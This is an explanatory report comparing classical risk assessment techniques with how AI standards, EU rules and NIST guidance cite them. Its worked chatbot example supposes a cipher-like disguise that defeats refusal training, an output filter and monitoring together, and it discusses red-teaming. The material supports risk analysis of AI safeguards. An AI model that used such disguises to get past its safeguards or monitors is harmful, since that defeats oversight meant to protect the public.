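# Classical risk assessment techniques in AI standards, general-purpose AI regulation and developers' risk assessments

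## Classical risk techniques and the IEC 31010 catalogue

A risk assessment technique is a defined procedure for finding, analysing or judging risks. Engineers devised many of the well-known ones for a particular industry and a particular kind of accident. Food producers, for example, use hazard analysis and critical control points to decide where to place their checks. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic technology, this technique began as a way of keeping food safe in NASA's space programme. Finance and general management later borrowed many of these techniques. Standards bodies and lawmakers now ask developers of advanced AI to assess risk as well, in documents such as ISO/IEC 23894, a risk management standard for AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform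 many different tasks. Readers of those documents need to know what the older techniques involve, because the amount of work required differs greatly depending on whether a document calls for a fault tree or only for suitable methods.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and the three steps

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pressurised tank or an AI model that can explain how to make a poison. Likelihood is the chance that the harm, or an event leading to it, happens. Severity is how bad the consequence would be.

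Risk vocabulary differs slightly between standards. IEC 31010, which catalogues risk assessment techniques, does not include hazard or severity among its own definitions. It defines "threat" as a potential source of danger or harm, and refers to the magnitude of consequences where an engineer would say severity. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), an identical national edition of IEC 31010, uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether expressed in words or numbers, and "probability" for a number between 0 and 1. It also stresses that a likelihood needs a stated population and period. In its example, a 5% chance that a supplier fails to deliver could refer to 5% of projects or 5% of suppliers, and to this month or any time.

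The usual order of work comes from ISO 31000, the general guideline on managing risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It divides risk assessment into three steps. The assessor first identifies risks by asking what could happen, how and why, then analyses their causes, existing controls, consequences and likelihood. Finally, the assessor evaluates the risks by comparing the results with the organisation's objectives and limits and deciding whether the risks need treatment. Setting the context comes before these steps and treating the risk comes after them. Monitoring and consultation continue throughout, and in practice people often repeat the process. The first edition of IEC 31010, IEC's *Risk management* (2009), presents the same steps as questions: what can happen and why, with what consequences, with what probability, what might reduce the consequence or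 probability, and whether the resulting level of risk is tolerable.

The last question is the easiest to skip. An organisation that has never stated how much risk it will accept can identify and analyse risks for months and still have no basis for a decision.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow ties

A chatbot with two safeguards can illustrate most of the techniques. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Suppose that, among requests for dangerous instructions, refusal training fails on 10% and the filter fails on 5%. All numbers in this example are invented.

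A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that produce it. Here the top event is "a harmful answer reaches the user". Both safeguards must fail for that to happen, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

That is 50 harmful answers in every 10,000 dangerous requests. If any one of several causes would be enough, the analyst uses an OR gate instead. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small.

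The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no worse at catching the answers that slip past refusal training than at catching any others. That is a lot to assume of two safeguards that one company may have built from similar data. So add a shared cause. Suppose that 3% of the dangerous requests come in some disguise, a cipher perhaps, that defeats the model's training and the filter together. The harmful answer now gets through if the disguise is present, or if it is absent and both safeguards fail separately:

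0.03 + (0.97 × 0.005) = 0.03485, or about 0.035

The estimate has gone up sevenfold, to roughly 350 in 10,000, and the disguise accounts for 86% of it. (The sum reads 0.10 and 0.05 as failure rates on undisguised requests. If those rates already include the disguised ones, the answer is about 0.031, so little hangs on the reading.)

The tree also helps engineers decide where to spend effort. Halving the filter's failure rate would halve the first estimate but lower the second only from 0.035 to 0.032. Halving the share of requests with a working disguise would lower the second to 0.020. An engineer who had left out the shared cause would have improved the filter and barely reduced the risk. In the text of IEC 31010 that Standards Malaysia adopted, the committee advises anyone examining controls to ask whether they work independently and whether a common cause could defeat them. It also warns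 that calculations which ignore correlation "may be grossly misleading".

An event tree runs the other way. It begins with a starting event and forks at each later barrier, according to whether the barrier works. Let the starting event be the harmful answer that got through, with its probability of 0.035, and let the next barrier be monitoring: staff or software review conversations afterwards and suspend the account before the user can act. If monitoring catches 80% of cases, the branches are:

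- caught: 0.035 × 0.80 = 0.028
- missed: 0.035 × 0.20 = 0.007

About 70 in 10,000 dangerous requests now end with a harmful answer that nobody catches in time. A further barrier would split each branch again, and the probabilities at the ends of the branches would still add up to the starting probability. The 80% figure also assumes independence, meaning that monitoring works equally well however the answer got through. If the monitors cannot read the disguise either, they catch 80% of the ordinary cases and none of the disguised ones, and the probability of a missed case is 0.031 instead of 0.007.

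A bow tie shows the causes and consequences of a critical event in one diagram. The event sits in the middle as the knot, with causes fanning out to the left, consequences to the right, and controls marked on the lines. In the example, refusal training and the filter go on the left and monitoring goes on the right. IEC describes the bow tie as a simplified fault tree joined to a simplified event tree, and notes that teams more often draw one directly in a workshop than derive it from finished trees. It needs no probabilities, which is a large part of its appeal, but it leaves out some of the trees' logic. Two safeguards in a row on one line look reassuring, but a team can draw them without checking whether a single disguise gets past both.

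### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

A Bayesian network handles the shared cause more naturally than a tree does. It is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which nodes directly influence which others. Each node has a table of probabilities given the nodes that point to it. In the chatbot example, the disguise is one node, with arrows to "refusal training fails" and "filter fails". Its advantage over a fault tree is that evidence about any node changes the probabilities of all the others. Before anyone looks at the logs, the chance that the filter fails on a dangerous request is about 0.08. If a log shows that refusal training failed on such a request, a disguise becomes more likely, and the chance that the filter fails on the same request rises to about 0.27. If both have failed, the chance that the request was disguised is 0.86.

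All these figures depend on single-number inputs, but in practice nobody knows that exactly 3% of requests are disguised. Monte Carlo simulation replaces each such number with a distribution. A computer draws a random value from every distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. Suppose refusal training fails on 5% to 15% of requests, the filter fails on 2% to 8%, and 1% to 5% of requests use the disguise, with every value in each range equally likely. The chance of a harmful answer then lies between 0.011 and 0.061, with the same average of 0.035 as before. Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how often the disguise appears, so a team with money for one more measurement would learn most by measuring that. The simulation adds no information about the inputs, so if the ranges are guesses, the resulting distribution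 is also a guess.

### Scores: FMEA and the risk matrix

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts instead of the accident. The team goes through a system component by component, or a process step by step, and asks how each one could fail, with what effect close by and on the system as a whole. Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores. One row for the chatbot might read: output filter misses instructions that the user has split across several messages; severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 4. The product is

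9 × 3 × 4 = 108

and the team works down the list from the highest product.

The listing is valuable and often turns up failures that nobody had thought about. Multiplying the scores has drawn steady criticism because they are ordinal, which means they give only an order. A 6 is worse than a 3, but not twice as bad. A second failure mode with scores of 5, 5 and 5 has a product of 125, which outranks the filter's 108. If the top two severity grades were relabelled from 9 and 10 to 15 and 20, their order would stay the same and no fact about the system would change, yet the filter's failure would score 180 and rank first. A severity of 3 with an occurrence of 9 also gives 108 at the same detection score, so a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can get the same product. The general rule in Standards Malaysia's text is to do no arithmetic on ordinal scales. The catalogue nonetheless includes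 risk indices, which IEC describes as ordinal scores for the factors behind a risk, multiplied and divided by one another, with the proviso that the scales should rest on evidence where possible.

A risk matrix, or heat map, is a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other. The assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour gives the risk's rating. The matrix is quick to read, but it hides the reasoning behind the ratings. If each likelihood band spans a factor of ten, the chatbot's 0.005 (two independent safeguards, no monitoring) and its 0.007 (a shared cause, with monitoring) fall in the same cell, even though they rest on very different reasoning and only the second takes the disguise into account. The committee lists the matrix under recording and reporting, and it seems well suited to those uses.

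### Judgement: scenario analysis and Delphi

A new technology may have no failure statistics from which to take numbers like those in the chatbot example. Two of the techniques organise judgement instead.

Scenario analysis means describing a plausible course of events in some detail and working through how it could unfold under different conditions. For the chatbot, a team might describe a user with a particular skill level and aim, then trace what that person asks, how the chatbot responds, where the plan stalls, and what the monitors would detect at each point. Analysts often discover the branches they need for a fault tree or event tree this way. A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable.

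The Delphi technique collects expert estimates through a series of questionnaires. Experts answer separately and anonymously, then see the others' answers and may revise their own in the next round. The anonymity is meant to stop a senior expert from settling the matter, and it distinguishes Delphi from informally consulting a few specialists. IEC gives the technique's purpose as gaining a consensus of opinion. If nobody has measured how often a disguise defeats both safeguards, a Delphi panel is one respectable way to arrive at the 3%. Informal consultation may produce the same number, but an outsider cannot tell how it was reached.

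The techniques differ greatly in what is needed before an assessment can start. Annex A of IEC 31010 contains ratings of these needs. The ratings for seven of the techniques above, taken from Standards Malaysia's edition, are as follows.

| Technique | Main use | Data needed to start | Expertise | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | eliciting views | none | moderate | medium |
| Bow tie | describing risk, analysing controls | low | low to moderate | low |
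| Event tree | analysing consequences and controls | low to medium | moderate | medium |
| Risk matrix | reporting and evaluating risks | medium | low to use, moderate to develop | low |
| Bayesian network | estimating risk, choosing between options | medium | high | medium to high |
| FMEA | identifying risks | depends on application | moderate | low to high |
| Fault tree | analysing causes and likelihood | high if quantitative | depends on complexity | medium to high |

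An organisation with little data and little time will tend to use the bow tie and the matrix. Neither would have exposed the sevenfold error in the chatbot example unless someone had already thought to look for it.

### IEC 31010 and its two editions

IEC published the current edition, *Risk management – Risk assessment techniques*, on 13 June 2019. IEC's technical committee on dependability prepared it with ISO's technical committee on risk management, and 44 of the 46 ISO members that voted approved it. It carries both organisations' logos but only IEC's prefix, so its correct name is IEC 31010. ISO's *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard* presents it as part of a joint toolbox that complements ISO 31000.

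Many people call IEC 31010 "ISO/IEC 31010", probably because of the first edition. Its 2009 cover reads "IEC/ISO 31010", although IEC's own summary uses only the prefix "IEC". The Slovenian standards institute reversed the order and published its national version as SIST ISO/IEC 31010:2011. All three names refer to the same standard, and its contents differ only by year.

The 2009 edition described 31 techniques in its Annex B. Annex B of IEC's *Risk management* (2019) describes 42, by a count of its headings that excludes the general introductions, and groups them under ten purposes.

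| Purpose | Entries | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting views from stakeholders and experts | 5 | brainstorming, Delphi, nominal group technique, interviews, surveys |
| Identifying risk | 5 | checklists and taxonomies, FMEA, hazard and operability studies, scenario analysis, structured what-if technique |
| Determining sources, causes and drivers | 2 | cindynic approach, fishbone diagram |
| Analysing controls | 3 | bow tie, hazard analysis and critical control points, layers of protection analysis |
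| Understanding consequences and likelihood | 10 | Bayesian analysis, Bayesian networks, business impact analysis, cause-consequence analysis, event tree, fault tree, human reliability analysis, Markov analysis, Monte Carlo simulation, privacy impact analysis |
| Analysing dependencies and interactions | 2 | causal mapping, cross impact analysis |
| Providing a measure of risk | 3 | toxicological risk assessment, value at risk, conditional value at risk |
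| Evaluating the significance of risk | 5 | "as low as reasonably practicable", frequency-number diagrams, Pareto charts, reliability centred maintenance, risk indices |
| Selecting between options | 4 | cost/benefit analysis, decision trees, game theory, multi-criteria analysis |
| Recording and reporting | 3 | risk registers, risk matrix, S-curves |

The revision of IEC 31010 dropped three headings from the 2009 edition (preliminary hazard analysis, root cause analysis and sneak circuit analysis) and added fourteen. Several of the new ones come from finance and management, such as value at risk, game theory and Pareto charts. Two others, causal mapping and cross impact analysis, deal with how risks affect one another.

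The IEC 31010 catalogue has no heading for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a technique that safety engineers often recommend for software-heavy systems. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst draws who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back, then looks for commands that would be dangerous if given, withheld, or given at the wrong time, and asks what could cause that. IEC stated in the 2009 edition that omitting a technique from the catalogue does not make it invalid, and the committee calls the list in the current edition non-exhaustive.

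### Choosing a technique and checking the result

Clause 7 of IEC 31010 covers how to choose a technique. Standards Malaysia's edition lists ten factors to consider: the purpose of the assessment, the needs of stakeholders, legal and contractual requirements, the operating environment, the importance of the decision, any criteria already set, the time available, the information available, the complexity of the situation, and existing expertise. The effort should grow with the significance of the decision, and using more than one technique can add understanding. As an example, the standard cites a separate IEC report on analysing complex systems by combining event trees, fault trees and Markov analysis, which tracks a system as it moves between states.

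The committee's view is that quantitative techniques generally need good data to produce meaningful results, but that applying one can still improve understanding when poor data leave the final figure uncertain. In the chatbot example, the 0.035 is not reliable, but trying to calculate it makes the analyst consider what the two safeguards have in common.

The committee does not recommend any technique or assess how well each one works in a given circumstance, and BSI, the British standards body, repeats that warning in its own notice of the standard. The committee says the techniques work best where complexity is moderate and some information exists, which matters for a technology as new as advanced AI. For very novel issues with high uncertainty and little experience, it says conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful", and it advises using several techniques to gain a partial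 understanding, then judging in the light of social values and stakeholders' views. Critics of applying these methods to AI have emphasized the novelty problem more than the committee does. Most of the techniques in Annex B also depend on someone being able to identify the risk or its source. The committee observes that an average consequence hides unlikely and severe outcomes, but it left out techniques for extreme values, which is a considerable gap for anyone mainly worried about a rare catastrophe.

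Clause 6.4 distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the analysis was done correctly, including whether the arithmetic holds and whether the results fit past experience or what happened afterwards. Validation checks whether it was the right analysis, with a suitable scope, credible assumptions and appropriate data. An AND gate that multiplies 0.10 by 0.05 to get 0.005 passes verification but fails validation if the safeguards share a weakness. Standards Malaysia's text suggests independent review for some situations. It also describes sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes, as with the halved failure rates above. Inputs that are critical to the result and likely to change need monitoring so that the assessment can be redone when they do. Whoever presents the results should state how confident they are in them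 and should not imply more certainty than they have.

IEC 31010 does not by itself oblige anyone to use these techniques. IEC publications take the form of recommendations, and the two annexes that contain all the techniques are informative, meaning they set no requirements, so a company could follow the whole standard without ever drawing a fault tree. The scope of the first edition also stated that the standard was "not intended for certification, regulatory or contractual use". The 2019 edition omits that sentence from its scope, and its introduction instead says that organisations that must assess risk for compliance purposes would benefit from formal, standardised techniques.

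Adoption of IEC 31010 by other standards bodies does not in itself oblige companies to use it. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, approved IEC's *Risk management* (2019) without modification as a European Standard, which obliged only national standards bodies, who had to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards by July 2022. Standards Malaysia describes its standards as voluntary unless a regulator makes them mandatory. The same holds for IEC 31010 elsewhere, so how binding it is depends on who cites it. The text has a stability date of 2027, when the IEC committee will reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

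### Strengths of reference, and questions for a developer's assessment

The force of a risk assessment technique comes from the document that cites it, so it matters exactly how the document does so. A standard, law or code can relate to a technique, such as the fault tree, in one of four ways.

- Required by name: whoever follows the document must use that technique.
- Offered by name as an example: the document names the technique as one way to meet a broader duty, and the reader may choose another.
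- Reached through another document: the technique does not appear, but the document refers to a second one that contains it. A bare reference to IEC 31010 puts all 42 entries within reach and obliges nobody to use a particular one.
- Not mentioned: neither the document nor anything it refers to for risk assessment contains the technique.

How strongly a document refers to a technique is separate from whether the document is legally binding. A voluntary guide can require a technique by name while a binding law mentions none.

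AI companies publish assessments of their own models, but a company may use the vocabulary of risk modelling without having carried out a technique, or carry one out under another name. Six questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. Is a pathway to harm set out? The chatbot example would only half pass, because it stops at an answer on a screen. A full pathway continues to what the user does with the answer and who gets hurt.
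2. Does the pathway branch? A single chain of events leaves out the other routes to the same harm, and also the points at which a safeguard might have stopped it.
3. Are there probabilities? Numbers, ranges or words can all serve, provided that the developer defines the words and names the population and the period.
4. Did the developer consult experts by a stated procedure? A Delphi study counts, as does any method that an outsider could repeat. A remark that experts gave their views does not.
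5. Does the assessment treat dependence between safeguards? The difference between 0.005 and 0.035 in the example came from this alone.
6. Does the result bear on the release decision? It does if the developer fixed beforehand what finding would delay or stop a release, and it may if the published reasoning runs from the finding to the decision. An assessment that the company finished after the model was already on sale could not have affected that choice, however good its fault tree.

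## ISO/IEC 23894 and related AI standards

ISO/IEC 23894 is the international guidance on managing risk from AI. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards, published it in February 2023 as a companion to the older ISO 31000 and left most questions of method to that guideline. None of the techniques catalogued in IEC 31010, such as fault trees and Delphi panels, appears in the headings of ISO/IEC 23894. A year later, SC 42 named a classical technique in a report on functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with the protective functions of machines.

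### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds to ISO 31000

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 follow those of ISO 31000, covering in order the principles, the framework for building risk management into an organisation, and the process of assessing and treating risk. Under each heading taken from ISO 31000, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the unchanged European edition, either gives some advice about AI or states only that the ISO 31000 guidance applies. Eight sub-clauses of the framework clause, including those on implementation and evaluation, contain only that statement.

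SC 42 mostly added guidance about an organisation's people and surroundings. It advises managers to keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI, to expect that AI may affect more people than they first foresaw, and to watch for a loss of expertise as staff come to rely on it. This advice is sensible but does not help an analyst estimate likelihood.

SC 42 wrote AI guidance for five of the eight principles in ISO 31000, but not for the principle that risk management should be "structured and comprehensive". Advice on techniques would fit best there, since the stated reason for the principle is that a structured approach helps to produce consistent and comparable results. Under the principle of using the best available information, SC 42 warns that for AI "historical information can be limited" and that expectations can change quickly. It says organisations "should take this into account"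 but does not explain how. An assessor might reasonably use the Delphi technique, but would have to learn about it from IEC 31010.

The normative references in ISO/IEC 23894 do not include a standard on classical risk assessment techniques. A normative reference is a document whose content counts, in whole or in part, as part of the standard that cites it. ISO/IEC 23894 has three: ISO 31000, the risk vocabulary in ISO Guide 73, and the AI vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989.

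Deussen, who edited ISO/IEC 23894 while working as Microsoft's national standards officer for Germany, told a workshop shortly before publication that the standard was "Guidance only!", with no requirements and no basis for certification (*Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, 2022). The standard deals with risks to the organisation, and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks.

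ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. Safety standards define it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the risk under the ISO 31000 definition is to its developer's objectives, which include staying in business and may include protecting the public. Under the safety definition, the risk is the probability of someone being poisoned combined with the severity of the harm. A fault tree can be used with either definition, but the top event would be different. SC 42 included a note on the two meanings and acknowledged that they often cause confusion.

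### Techniques in the risk assessment clause

Clause 6.4, on risk assessment, takes up about four pages. ISO sells the full text, and the free samples stop at clause 6.3.3, so public evidence about clause 6.4 is indirect. Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), an identical national edition, has a public contents list with every sub-heading. A comparison table on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the same sub-headings, and Deussen's slides list some of the content under them. The last column below, which is not part of ISO/IEC 23894, pairs each task with techniques from IEC 31010 that could be used to carry it out.

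| Sub-clause | Task | Techniques that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4.2.2 | identify assets and their value to the organisation, individuals and society | interviews, surveys |
| 6.4.2.3 | identify risk sources | checklists, fishbone diagram |
| 6.4.2.4 | identify potential events and outcomes | scenario analysis, FMEA |
| 6.4.2.5 | identify controls | bow tie, layers of protection analysis |
| 6.4.2.6 | identify consequences | event tree |
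| 6.4.3.2 | assess consequences | event tree, business impact analysis |
| 6.4.3.3 | assess likelihood | fault tree, Bayesian network, Delphi |
| 6.4.4 | compare results with the risk criteria | frequency-number diagrams, risk indices |

A good assessment needs the tasks in clause 6.4, but an organisation could complete them either by using many of the techniques in the catalogue or by filling in a spreadsheet with one line for each task. Deussen's slides, the two lists of headings and the summary of the standard in the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026) do not name any technique or mention IEC 31010. None of them quotes the wording of clause 6.4, so the clause could still mention either in passing. Likelihood gets the least attention in the slides. Deussen listed three points to consider when assessing consequences, including intangible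 impacts, but gave only a heading for likelihood. An earlier slide lists "tools and techniques" as something to settle when defining the scope of the work, which leaves the choice to the organisation.

Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 lists seven common sources of AI risk: a complex environment, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware, the system's life cycle, and the readiness of the technology. An assessor who goes down this list is using a checklist, a technique that has its own entry in IEC 31010, although ISO/IEC 23894 does not name it. A checklist covers only what its compilers thought of, and none of the seven headings is about a user who deliberately asks for dangerous help.

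DIN, the German standards institute, publishes a list of the documents that ISO/IEC 23894 references, and IEC 31010 is not on it. This suggests that the bibliography does not direct readers to IEC 31010's catalogue of techniques, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits Guide 73 and a governance standard that the text certainly cites. Two of the listed documents contain a technique. One is a guideline on privacy impact assessment, which IEC 31010 also covers, and the other is the functional safety report that names FMEA.

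The remaining route is through ISO 31000, where a diligent reader has a fair chance of finding the companion catalogue, IEC 31010. Even if ISO 31000 lists IEC 31010, the catalogue is two steps away from ISO/IEC 23894, and an organisation can skip the second step while still following both texts. On the available evidence, the fault tree counts at most as "reached through another document", the third of the four strengths of reference.

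People who assess AI systems seem to have noticed the gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out a method for checking systems against the law and matches each task to supporting standards. For risk identification, it lists ISO/IEC 23894 and, separately, the IEC 31010 catalogue of techniques, which the method's designers added themselves.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a required assessment with no set method

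ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is stricter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to establish a risk assessment process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. The process must cover consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, and must assess the realistic likelihood of each risk "where applicable". Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to carry out the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and to keep the results.

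Neither clause names a technique. SC 42 states in the introduction that the document avoids specific guidance on management processes, and that organisations can combine other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience. Notes in the text refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with risk management, which refers to ISO 31000. IEC 31010 is not among the 29 entries in the bibliography.

A company could therefore satisfy clause 6.1.2 with either a fault tree or a risk matrix. An auditor might cite the word "valid" to object to a matrix that hid a weakness shared by two safeguards, but little else in the clause would support the objection. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes the broader criticism that ISO/IEC 42001 governs whether an organisation has a policy or procedure, not what its model does under test. That seems right, and it limits what an outsider can learn about a particular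 model from a certificate. The standard does require designated managers to approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk after an assessment.

### Why functional safety names its techniques

Functional safety concerns whether the parts of a machine meant to keep people safe will work when needed. Its main standard is the IEC 61508 series, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) relates AI to that series. As a technical report, it informs engineers and sets no requirements. It gives both definitions of risk but uses only the safety one.

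Clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469 applies process FMEA, the step-by-step form of the technique, to the offline training of AI. An invented example is a camera system that must stop a factory press when a hand comes near. Its makers collect images, label them, train a model, and compress the model to fit on a small chip. At the labelling step, the team might note that annotators overlook hands in dark gloves, that the model would then fail to recognise gloved hands, and that a second annotator checking a sample would probably catch the mistake. At the compression step, it might note that the smaller model performs worse in poor light. Each finding gives the team something to check or change before the press goes into service.

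"Offline" means that training ends before use begins, so training is a fixed sequence that people can inspect, like a production line. In the introduction to TR 5469, SC 42 cautions that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The clause on process FMEA is at most a page long, and the preceding clause on fault models is about as short. The report's larger contribution is an annex on how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI, and a scheme for deciding how much is at stake.

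That scheme sorts uses of AI into levels from A to D. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, with A1 for AI that can make automated decisions and A2 for AI that cannot, such as in diagnostics. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the designers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough to prevent any effect. The press camera belongs in A1. If the same camera counted finished parts on a computer with no connection to the brake, it would belong in D.

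The techniques fit here because IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For the press, the hazardous event is closing on a hand, and the safe state is standing still. An analyst can put that event at the top of a fault tree and include the camera missing the hand as one of the branches. Functional safety engineers had also used these techniques on hardware and ordinary software long before anyone proposed using AI in safety functions such as braking, so SC 42 was extending an existing practice.

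Users decide what a general-purpose model is for, often after release. There is no agreed list of hazardous events for the model and no single safe state short of switching it off. The first verification problem that SC 42 lists in TR 5469 is that AI components have no specification in advance. For a general-purpose model, this problem extends to the whole product. Some parts of a chatbot service are more clearly defined. An output filter that must block instructions for making nerve agents has a stated job and a recognisable way of failing, so FMEA or a fault tree suits the filter better than it suits the model behind it.

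ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification on AI in road vehicles, covers how the ISO 26262 series of vehicle functional safety standards applies to the development of AI systems.

SC 42 is replacing TR 5469 with a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures, which engineers are to apply together with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, as described in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples of application. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI reports no change of scope from TR 5469, except that the text also considers how security threats can affect safety. If Part 1 keeps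 process FMEA, it could become a requirement for AI in safety functions, but this is not yet certain because the published scope mentions techniques only in general.

### prEN 18228 and the role of harmonised standards

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to run a risk management system, but does not specify which techniques to use. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written while the Act was still a proposal, concluded that providers would have to rely on existing methods to identify risks, and referred readers to the parts of IEC 31010 on identifying risks and their causes.

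Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them and publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may comply with the law in another way, but those who follow a harmonised standard gain a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives providers a much stronger incentive than they have to follow ISO/IEC 23894. The European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 does not serve as a harmonised standard for the Act, and *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for documenting AI systems, cites earlier work that found both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for the Act's risk management requirements.

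The draft European Standard intended for the purpose is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*. It concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. According to the abstract reproduced in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, providers must identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. These terms come from product safety, where the classical techniques are well established. Providers must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, with which they could compare a fault tree's result, but the draft does not specify the acceptable levels.

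The published abstracts do not mention any technique, but this is weak evidence that the draft contains none, since an abstract is unlikely to list the contents of an annex. Checking requires buying the draft, which DIN sells from €173.40. Access to this kind of work has itself drawn complaints. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in the development of AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

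Progress on prEN 18228 has been slow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters had finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dated May, is the version that went to national members for public enquiry. The Finnish comment round ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), and the German one from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The drafters still have to deal with the comments after an enquiry, so nobody could rely on prEN 18228 for a presumption of conformity in late 2026. EN 18286, the related standard on quality management, was further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its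 reference in the Official Journal on 19 October.

Even when finished, prEN 18228 would be for companies that build AI systems, not for developers of the most capable models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The standard belongs to the part on AI systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model would use it to assess the tool, while the model's developer would use the EU's code of practice. That code and some US state laws refer to international standards, so ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 can also reach model developers that way.

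## NIST guidance and the US state laws that refer to standards

In the United States, guidance on AI risk comes mostly from NIST and is voluntary. State laws impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models, but largely let them choose their own standards and methods. NIST's main AI guidance does not call for fault trees. An older NIST guide to information security suggests using them, and NIST's draft on the misuse of AI models cites that guide.

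### The AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023) describes it as a voluntary framework with four functions. Govern covers policy and culture, Map puts risks in context, Measure assesses and quantifies them, and Manage covers the response. Map roughly matches the context and identification stages of ISO 31000, and Measure matches its analysis stage.

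NIST divides each function into subcategories, which state outcomes instead of procedures. Under Map, an organisation documents its risk tolerance and the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, drawing on past uses, incident reports and outside feedback. Under Measure, it picks approaches and metrics for measuring risks, starting with the most significant, and records those it cannot measure. None of the subcategories mentions fault trees, FMEA or the Delphi method. NIST also lets organisations choose which subcategories to apply.

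The companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. For likelihood and magnitude, it suggests a scale of impact, which could be as simple as red, amber and green or involve simulation or econometrics. A three-colour scale is roughly equivalent to one of the two axes of a risk matrix, so an organisation can follow the Playbook with very little analysis.

NIST finalised the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content, and sets out 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. The actions repeatedly call for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make the system fail. One recommends it for finding unforeseen "failure modes", a term also used in FMEA. However, FMEA covers every part in turn, while a red team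 looks for any weakness it can exploit and may leave most of the system unexamined.

Red-teaming has no entry in the IEC 31010 catalogue. It is good at finding weaknesses that a desk exercise misses. In the earlier chatbot example, a red team might well have discovered the disguise that defeats both safeguards. But it could not have shown that 3% of dangerous requests use that disguise, because its attempts are not a sample of what real users do.

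### AI 800-1: from threat profile to release decision

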